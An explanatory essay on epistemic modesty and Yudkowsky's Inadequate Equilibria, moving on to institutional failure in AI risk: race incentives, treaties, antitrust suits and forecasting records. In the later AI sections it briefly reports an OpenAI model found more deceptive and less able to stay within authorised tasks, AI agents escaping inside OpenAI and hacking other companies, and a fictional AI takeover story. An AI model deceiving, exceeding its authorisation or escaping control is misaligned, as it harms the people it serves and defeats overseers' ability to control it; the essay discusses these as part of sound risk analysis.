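Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that you should defer to experts and epistemic peers rather than to everybody, and give your own opinion no more weight than that of one peer, meaning someone as likely to be right as you are. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are peers who have told each other everything they know about a tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance it's an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. Oliver, who can't judge the tree himself, has no reason to favour either of them, so his best guess is 60%.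 Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also settle on 60%, because the right answer can't depend on which of them you are. If Adam goes back up to 70% because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already his reason for saying 80%.

Philosophers call this the equal weight view. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argued that without it, you could conclude that you are a better judge than a peer just by noting your disagreements and assuming that the peer was wrong in most of them.

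Larger groups do better still. If people's guesses scatter randomly around the truth, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. It is about a third of one person's error for 10 people and a tenth for 100. But this only works if their errors are independent, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares.

Deference can destroy that independence. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each blending what they see with the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right weight. Lewis had already suggested a sensible solution, which is to tell other people what you would believe from the evidence alone and use the average only for your own decisions.

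He also accepts that bad incentives can corrupt experts, but asks how you are any better. Economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs have them too and know less economics. He had looked at people with a reputation for being correct contrarians, and his impression, not based on a count, was that they were right more often than chance but wrong more often than not.

Strong modesty is awkward to defend because few people accept it. If Lewis deferred to philosophers and his cleverest friends about how to handle disagreement, he would have to give up strong modesty. He makes an exception for modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.

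Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about religion. Most people believe in God, so it seems a consistent majoritarian should too. When he put this to someone who had defended modesty, they answered "Just no." Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts most believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter the field. Those are good reasons, but somebody else could weigh them differently, so even a very modest person has to use their own judgement about whose opinions to count.

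### When rational people can't disagree

Modesty also draws support from a theorem. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't have common knowledge that they disagree. An ideal Bayesian updates their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, and a prior is what someone believes before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

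Lewis borrows an example from Finney to show how this works. Somebody tosses two coins, tells you that the first landed heads, and tells a friend that the second did. You each announce a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had heard "tails" would have announced zero, so you can each infer that the other heard "heads", and you both move to 100%. You now agree, whereas averaging your estimates would have kept you at 50%.

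Hanson and another economist, Tyler Cowen, extended the result to weaker assumptions. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, a review of the book, Hanson (2017) puts it in terms of meta-rationality, which is skill at judging how reliable your own and other people's reasoning is. Suppose two people are trying to be accurate, understand how disagreement works, and know this about each other. They shouldn't be able to foresee that they will disagree, even if they have different information and make different errors.

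Yudkowsky accepts this, but the theorem doesn't tell you to defer to everyone you argue with. If two people with the same prior keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake, and that may not be you. He therefore makes a special effort to agree only with people whose meta-rationality he trusts. He once argued with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). He wanted to write a careful script for local groups, and she wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. They spent a couple of months on the script, and it failed. An outsider would have backed Yudkowsky, who had the more impressive record at the time. But Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was right, and he has hesitated to disagree with her since.

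### Dreamers and rocks

Yudkowsky agrees that a disagreement alone doesn't tell you who is right, so he wants you to look at the question itself. He recommends spending most of your time on questions like Japan's interest rates, less on how reliable you and other people are, and very little on how well you judge reliability.

Yudkowsky objects to ignoring what you know about yourself when you judge whether you are overrating yourself. The Dunning-Kruger figures describe typical people, and you have more specific information about yourself. He has studied Bayes's rule and practised techniques for dropping bad beliefs sooner, so he thinks he should estimate the accuracy of people who have done the same.

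A modest person will reply that a crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky answers with an example about dreams. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and usually don't realise when they are dreaming. If you could only count yourself among "people who think they're awake", you would have to put the chance that you are asleep right now at about 33%, which is absurd. Being awake gives you evidence that a dreamer lacks, even though a dreamer could claim to have it. Similarly, you can work out that you aren't a rock, even though a rock can't work out that it is one.

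This is a good answer to the claim that you may never use evidence a fool would misuse, but you still need to know which evidence is good. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, describes three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus and could see that the other two were deluded. Alexander imagines that one has heard the Archangel Gabriel and another has seen the Holy Spirit as a dove. Each has a detailed reason for thinking his own case is different, and each would do better to ignore it.

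After arguing against modesty on its merits, Yudkowsky suggests two reasons people find it attractive. One is anxious underconfidence, a fear of failing that is far out of proportion to the consequences. He recalls someone who liked physics but was on course to become a nurse, because nursing felt certain to work out. The other is status regulation, the urge to slap down people who claim more status than they have. Someone who feels it may hear "I have an idea for treating winter depression" as "I'm better than doctors". Yudkowsky says he doesn't feel this urge himself. His evidence comes mostly from conversations, in which he hears many accusations of overconfidence and very few of underconfidence, although both are mistakes.

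A simpler explanation for that imbalance is that people may complain more about overconfidence because there is more of it. If half of people are 90% sure of something and the other half are 90% sure of the opposite, only half of them are right. Alexander also doubts the point about status. If someone who has never taken a maths class announces that he has solved a famous open problem, we doubt him because such people are nearly always wrong. Alexander suspects that modest people are sometimes misapplying a rule of thumb that usually works.

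### How often can you expect to be right?

Yudkowsky doesn't promise that readers can beat the experts whenever they like. He gives three rates of success for a realistic lifetime:

- You might substantially improve on what your civilisation knows zero to two times, after years of work. A few people manage more, but anyone who needs their toes to count the occasions is a crackpot.
- About once a year, you might combine existing ideas into something that beats the best standard option, for yourself only, after a few weeks of research and a lot of testing. His light bulbs are an example.
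- You might often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, if you can follow the arguments reasonably well and see strong signs of who is more reliable.

He thinks it is far easier to identify the right expert than to become one, just as it's easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it yourself.

Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. He once endorsed Gary Taubes's theories about obesity and later decided he had been badly wrong. He also bet $25 at even odds that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, and lost. He tells readers to bet real money because losing it makes a mistake harder to ignore.

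Yudkowsky counts some of his work on decision theory among his few major contributions. A commenter on his first chapter recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers had sent one of Yudkowsky's papers on the subject to about six leading decision theorists, and that none of them was impressed. The theorists may have been wrong, but Lewis proposes that anyone who believes they have seen something the experts missed should test it this way, by showing it to the experts and seeing how many change their minds.

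### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with a dispute between experts. In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky had left Japan out of an estimate of economic growth because he thought its central bank was holding the country back by creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, given that Japan also had a shrinking and ageing population, few women in work, and heavy regulation, and that macroeconomists have little data and tend to predict badly.

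Yudkowsky hadn't worked out the right policy himself. He had read economics bloggers, including Scott Sumner, had seen some of them make correct predictions, and thought he could follow the argument. He also had no particular reason to expect the Bank to get it right, since its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows.

Alexander illustrates the incentive problem with invented scores for a central banker's reputation:

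| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Create little money | +10 | 0 |
| Create a lot of money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of booming if the Bank creates little money and a 65% chance if it creates a lot. For the banker, creating little money scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and creating a lot scores 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3, so the banker does better by choosing the policy that is worse for the country.

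Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real GDP immediately grew by 2.3% after trending downward. He concludes that a lack of money had kept the economy far below its capacity.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first chapter pointed out that Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2.0% in the United States, where the period ended in a financial bubble. Japanese unemployment never went above 5.6%. The commenter argued that this was a poor example of experts obviously blundering, without claiming that the Bank had been right. A gap of 0.6 points a year adds up to about 9% over 15 years, so Japan may well have had something to gain. But we can't work out from one growth figure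 how much of the growth came from the new money, especially since the government was also spending more.

The Bank had aimed for 2% inflation within about two years, but didn't reach it on a lasting basis until 2022, when import prices were rising sharply. In December 2024 it published a review of its own policies, concluding that the easing had helped the economy on balance but had raised inflation less than it expected. The Bank has some interest in judging its own policies favorably. Still, the critics were probably right that Japan needed easier money, and too optimistic about how much it would achieve.

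Even if the Bank of Japan's critics were completely right, modest epistemology might still be defensible. Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. Another commenter argued that a modest person could have noticed that economists with a good record disagreed with the Bank, and sided with them without understanding the argument. To test modesty, you would need a case in which Yudkowsky had relied on his own economics, without any expert's support, and had been right.

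A defender of the book took the example to make a different point, that institutions like the Bank are wrong often enough that you need only moderate evidence to conclude they are wrong this time, even if you can't say why. This is reasonable, but someone who accepts modest epistemology could agree and use other economists' opinions as the evidence.

Sumner himself is surprisingly modest. Lewis quotes him as saying that he argues for his own view to nudge the profession towards the truth, but that if somebody made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own.

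### Hanson: two books in one

Hanson recommends most of *Inadequate Equilibria* but considers it two separate books. He thinks the longer one explains very well how people can improve on official advice by acting for themselves. For example, you can sometimes use a map to find a better route than the road signs give, because officials choose some signs to please residents who want less traffic. He also thinks that medical advisers recommend too much treatment and investment advisers too much active investing. In these cases you can see what biases the advice, and you are free to ignore it.

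None of this helps you decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, since both may work in broken institutions. To choose reliably between them, you would have to be more meta-rational than the experts, not just more than the average person. Hanson allows that knowing about Bayes's rule and cognitive biases might be a sign of meta-rationality, as might relevant experience, which Yudkowsky often lacks. But Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people with this knowledge pick experts better, let alone so much better that they should disagree as freely as he does.

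Yudkowsky's partial answer is to watch who gets near-term predictions right, which you can do without being cleverer than the experts. But many disputes produce no prediction that you can check before you have to choose. His comparison with the race doesn't help much either, because you can still pick the wrong runner even if picking is easier than running. Yudkowsky concedes that many people who go looking for contrarian experts end up trusting faith healers.

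In an accompanying essay that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky notes that around 10% of undergraduates don't show a given bias in laboratory tests, and thinks that with practice he could match those who avoid overconfidence. That sounds achievable, but avoiding one bias in a laboratory is very different from choosing correctly between two economists.

Hanson tries to connect the two books himself. Experts in a broken institution may deny that it's broken, and others may hesitate to contradict them because of their status. Someone willing to be cynical could then be right more often, at least when siding with low-status experts against high-status ones. But Yudkowsky often seems to favour the high-status experts, so this argument can justify only part of his view. Hanson's best guess is that Yudkowsky believes he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. People on opposing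 sides of many disputes believe the same of themselves.

He makes an exception for people attempting a big advance. They may do well to assume they have good judgment on that topic, since the attempt is much more likely to succeed if they do.

### Alexander: the father and the time-shares

Yudkowsky writes that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else and accomplishing great things. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to prevent blunders. His father used to attend sales presentations for time-shares (shares in a holiday property) and come out convinced every time. When the family reminded him that everybody who bought one regretted it, he would answer that the salespeople had explained why theirs had no hidden problems. Eventually he realized that he was just one more person persuaded by a sales pitch, and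 that such people are nearly always wrong, so he didn't buy, even though the offer still sounded good to him.

Asking how often people in his position had been wrong helped him more than thinking about the salespeople's incentives would have. That could lead to the same decision, since they gain if he buys, but he presumably knew they were selling something and found them convincing anyway.

Yudkowsky answers that his readers are better judges than most people, and that the people he meets are more often too timid than too bold. He estimates that about 90% of the advice he gives in person on this subject is to be less underconfident. Alexander agrees that the readers are probably unusually rational. But he compares the argument to a book that tells you to buy lots of stocks because you are great at investing, in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. The advice may be good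 for Buffett, but anyone else who opens the package has to decide whether they are like him, and bad investors can easily think they are.

The book offers some protection against blunders. Yudkowsky tells readers to run cheap tests and to change their minds quickly when the evidence contradicts them. If the $600 of light bulbs had not helped his wife, he would have lost only the money. This advice won't help with a choice that is expensive or hard to reverse, like buying a time-share or refusing treatment for cancer. Before making such a choice, it is safer to find out, as Alexander's father did, what happened to other people who were just as convinced.

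## Institutional failure in arguments about AI risk

Yudkowsky thinks that building an AI much more capable than people is about as irreversible as a choice can be. If it goes badly wrong, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. He doesn't argue for this in *Inadequate Equilibria*, where he mostly uses AI to illustrate other points.

Yudkowsky's example is alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue goals that people would want it to have. He recalls that before 2015 researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He thinks academics can leave useful work undone, because an unfashionable subject can attract few citations and grants however important it is. So the neglect of a field is only weak evidence that there is nothing useful to do in it, though it is no evidence that the work will succeed.

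### Could MIRI do better than academia?

On a trip to Europe, Yudkowsky met people working on threats to humanity's survival, and several asked why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that MIRI was funded by individual donations, so its researchers didn't have to publish constantly or compete for space in the best journals and could take on long, risky projects. He meant this as an ordinary point about incentives, but his listeners seemed to think he was claiming that MIRI's people were superior to academics.

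A commenter on that chapter objected that academics who complain about academia may still think it the best place for long-term research. Grant reviewers know roughly as much as the applicant, while donors usually know much less. On this view, MIRI had escaped a bad incentive but also lost a good check on its work. Another critic applied the book's method to MIRI, arguing that it pays its staff to work on a hard problem, which gives them a reason not to notice an easy solution.

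In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson raises a different worry, that the advantage of acting alone mostly disappears if you have to work through institutions too. Yudkowsky could hang up light bulbs by himself, but a research institute has to raise money, recruit people and persuade others to use its results.

MIRI's record gives the critics some support. By MIRI's own account, its president, Nate Soares, wrote in 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". We can't tell from this whether academics would have done better on the same problems. The admission may even count slightly in favour of MIRI's incentives, since a researcher with a grant to renew might have found it harder to announce the failure.

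MIRI (2024) said in its April newsletter that its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. Hanson's objection therefore applies to far more of MIRI's work than it did in 2017.

### From an empty field to a treaty

Yudkowsky's later case for expecting institutions to mishandle AI can be put in four steps:

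1. Developers collect much of the gain from pushing ahead, while everyone shares the danger.
2. Governments and the public can't easily tell a true warning from a false alarm.
3. A company or country that slows down alone gives up its lead without removing the danger.
4. Institutions are therefore unlikely to respond well without a binding agreement.

He has made versions of most of these points himself. The arrangement is this report's interpretation, as is matching them to the bad incentives, lemons problem and inferior equilibria of Moloch's Toolbox.

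Much of the argument appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to kill everyone. He supposes that two years after one developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so that if DeepMind refused to run a system because it was planning to kill people, Facebook would build a similar one two years later.

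He also complains that AI safety researchers choose problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thinks a billion dollars of new funding would produce mostly noise because the field can't recognise real progress. This argument closely resembles the book's toy model of academics chasing citations. But he uses the book's vocabulary only in passing, when he describes effective altruists as too "modest" to trust their own judgement about the flaws in an AI company's plan.

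In MIRI's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky grades AI projects as adequate or not, partly by whether the people in command are willing to try to align AI at all. "Adequate" has a slightly different meaning here than in the book, because it describes a project that is good enough for a dangerous job.

Two months before *AGI Ruin*, on April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts his claim that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". A later clarification, which Yudkowsky endorsed, identified only the post's title and one answer as jokes. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival (the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of non-survival). Raising the chance of survival from 1%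 to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. So you can think that institutions will almost certainly fail and still have a reason to improve them.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thought that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares propose a treaty that would come close to such a halt. It would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity as a whole.

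Yudkowsky wants governments to police the world's computer chips, which is in some tension with his account of their failure to fix an intravenous feed for babies. The two positions don't contradict each other, because getting everyone to move at once is also the book's remedy for people stuck on Craigslist. But his proposal requires governments to be better at this than his general view of them suggests.

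### Who bears the danger?

The claim about incentives needs more care here than in most of the book's examples, because an AI executive would die with everybody else if AI killed everyone, whereas a central banker doesn't lose a fortune when the economy shrinks. The incentive is bad only because the executive's life is one of 8.3 billion at risk, and because the company gets the profits and prestige. An executive who thinks the risk is small might accept it without asking the rest of us.

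In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky warns against the kind of simple explanation that would say AI executives don't care whether people die. He imagines someone claiming that babies die because their parents don't love them, and replies that some parents drove for hours every month to get Omegaven from Boston. He writes that a person who looks for inadequacy will find it everywhere, and that this is no better than being blind.

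By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the cynical explanation. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

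So a leading company will sometimes delay a product on safety grounds. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few customers want an AI that deceives them and does things they didn't ask for. It also kept developing more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November GPT-6.2 Astra was out and matched the best rival model on one index of capabilities.

### Warnings and false alarms

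Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect one clear warning to settle the matter. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the 2025 book's online supplement, they argue that an AI weak enough to be caught won't look like a threat to everybody. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, companies could say that bad people were the real danger and that defending against them required building an AI quickly. Developers also have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, "even in their own minds".

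They compare this with COVID. Many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, but by August 2025 governments still hadn't agreed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. This is a fair example of a missed lesson, though a selective one, since researchers developed vaccines within a year.

Many warnings are wrong, which is a good reason to be slow to believe them. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions the Y2K computer bug and Malthus's predictions about population, and notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is the lemons problem again, because a listener who can't judge the argument has to judge the person making it, and that person may have been wrong before.

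An endorsement from someone respected can help. Ben Bernanke, whom Yudkowsky had cited in 2017 as a critic of the Bank of Japan, recommended the 2025 book, as did several former officials. Bernanke is an economist, however, so his support is better evidence that the warning is respectable than that it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that some officials in Washington agree with them but can't do much unless many more get involved.

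The events of 2026 made it harder to dismiss the warnings as being about behavior seen only in the lab. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They accuse OpenAI of being only partly open about this at the end of July, and say the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements implied.

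You would expect roughly that from a company with a reason to play down bad news, but also from one that didn't yet know the whole story, so we can't tell from the delay alone which it was. None of these agents was a superintelligence, so someone who already thought better security would be enough could read the incidents as support for that view.

### What happens if one company stops?

Suppose two companies can either race to build a dangerous AI or pause. If both pause, each gains 5. A company that races alone gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gains 4. But if anyone races, there is some chance of a catastrophe, in which each company loses 100 and gains nothing. The first company's average results, with these invented numbers, are:

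| | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first races | 7.8 | −12 |
| Only the second races | −2 | −20 |
| Both race | 1.9 | −16.8 |

At a risk of 2%, each company does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone would have to enforce a pause. At 20%, neither company would want to break a joint pause, but if one races, the other still does better by racing too. This is the Craigslist problem, in which people mainly need a way to switch at the same time. The situation changes from the first problem to the second at a risk of about 4.5%.

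If every developer believed Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, each would have a selfish reason to comply with a treaty. Because many think the risk is much lower, the treaty has to be strong enough to bind people who would rather break it. That may be why the Carnegie Endowment, which interviewed Soares, describes his proposal as a "binding freeze" on most advanced AI research.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes the model's assumption that a company can't reduce the danger by stopping alone. It notes that at least three AI companies have said something like "we might prefer to slow down, but the others would go ahead recklessly". If one of them gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments would have to take notice. People would have good reason to believe the company, because a false alarm would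 be so expensive.

Nobody has tried anything so drastic. But *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has taken some steps alone, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for legislation to pace the most advanced AI. Companies evidently have some room to act before their rivals do, though perhaps not enough to give up the lead.

AI companies that try to slow down together can face antitrust claims. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman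 had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

The suit shows that calling for a joint pause can get you sued, but an allegation doesn't establish that the law forbids companies to cooperate on safety. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less for their money, and a court may find it hard to tell that apart from an agreement to release less dangerous AI. This fits the book's picture of sensible rules that combine badly, although Yudkowsky doesn't make the comparison himself.

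Governments can make agreements that companies can't. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". These statements suggest that both rivals have some interest in restraint.

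But Trump gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, yet Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Negotiators often keep early discussions private, so we shouldn't conclude that the leaders agreed on nothing. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping to guardrails that nobody has defined. Anthony Aguirre had made a similar complaint in *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute after a UN meeting in September. He welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

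### Will institutions adapt?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with a lot of what Yudkowsky had written about institutions, including that there may be no consensus that AI is dangerous until the danger is already serious, and that the world may respond unproductively even then. He also thought that many alignment projects avoid the main difficulties.

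However, Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's idea that survival depends on a "pivotal act", a single step by which the first developer of AGI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He expected trustworthy AI systems to lower the risk gradually. They could do alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. He also did not think that survival requires the kind of complete plan Yudkowsky demands. If he is right, institutions can start out badly and still improve in time.

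That depends heavily on how much time they get. In November 2026, Christiano warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast about how fast AI might advance. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

Kraus also criticises the 2025 book for sometimes assuming that society will develop superintelligence without recognising the danger. Job losses, scams and autonomous weapons could alarm the public long before then, which could lead to regulation. Kraus finds the book's fictional takeover unconvincing for this reason. In the story, an AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation anywhere.

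Kraus was right about this. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and by then OpenAI had shelved a model over its test results and heads of government were discussing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had described humanity's response to earlier warnings as "a collective shrug", which no longer seems accurate. They could fairly answer that people can be alert to the danger and still fail to agree on anything.

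### Whom should you trust about AI?

Most readers can't judge how hard alignment is, so they need a way to decide whose opinion to rely on. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people worried about AI were relying too much on Yudkowsky's opinion. He pointed to the failed prediction about nanotechnology, and to Yudkowsky's early belief that his own small institute might build advanced AI by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was also confident that AI could leap ahead suddenly in one small project, without needing much computing power.

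Defenders replied that Yudkowsky made the earliest of these predictions when he was about twenty and had long since disowned them. They also objected that a list of failures leaves out his biggest success, taking the danger of AI seriously many years before most experts did. Both replies are reasonable, but his position in the 2008 debate is harder to excuse, because the leading systems have come from companies with enormous computing power and progress has been more gradual than he expected.

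Yudkowsky has also erred in the other direction. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he mentions that John, the friend who questioned him about Japan, won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky thought.

This is a good reason not to adopt his numbers, such as the 99.5% chance of being killed by AI that he once quoted to the journalist Kevin Roose, but not to ignore his arguments. You don't need to accept that number to want a treaty, since in the example with two companies a joint pause was already better for both at a risk of 2%.

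If Yudkowsky's forecasts are unreliable, a modest person might turn to people with better records, such as superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. But in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

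Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

So the usual outside view was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve, and people with an obvious motive to exaggerate made fairly accurate predictions. Anyone who dismissed the danger mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away should now take it more seriously. But predicting how fast AI improves is a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

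Suppose Alice and Bob have both raised their estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 20% to 80%. Alice thinks a superintelligence would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, so her overall estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 4%. Bob thinks the chance is 99%, so his rises from about 20% to about 79%. They agree about the pace of AI, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about twenty. Todd's scores don't show which of them is right. Another year without a catastrophe won't either, because both expect to survive until somebody builds a superintelligence.
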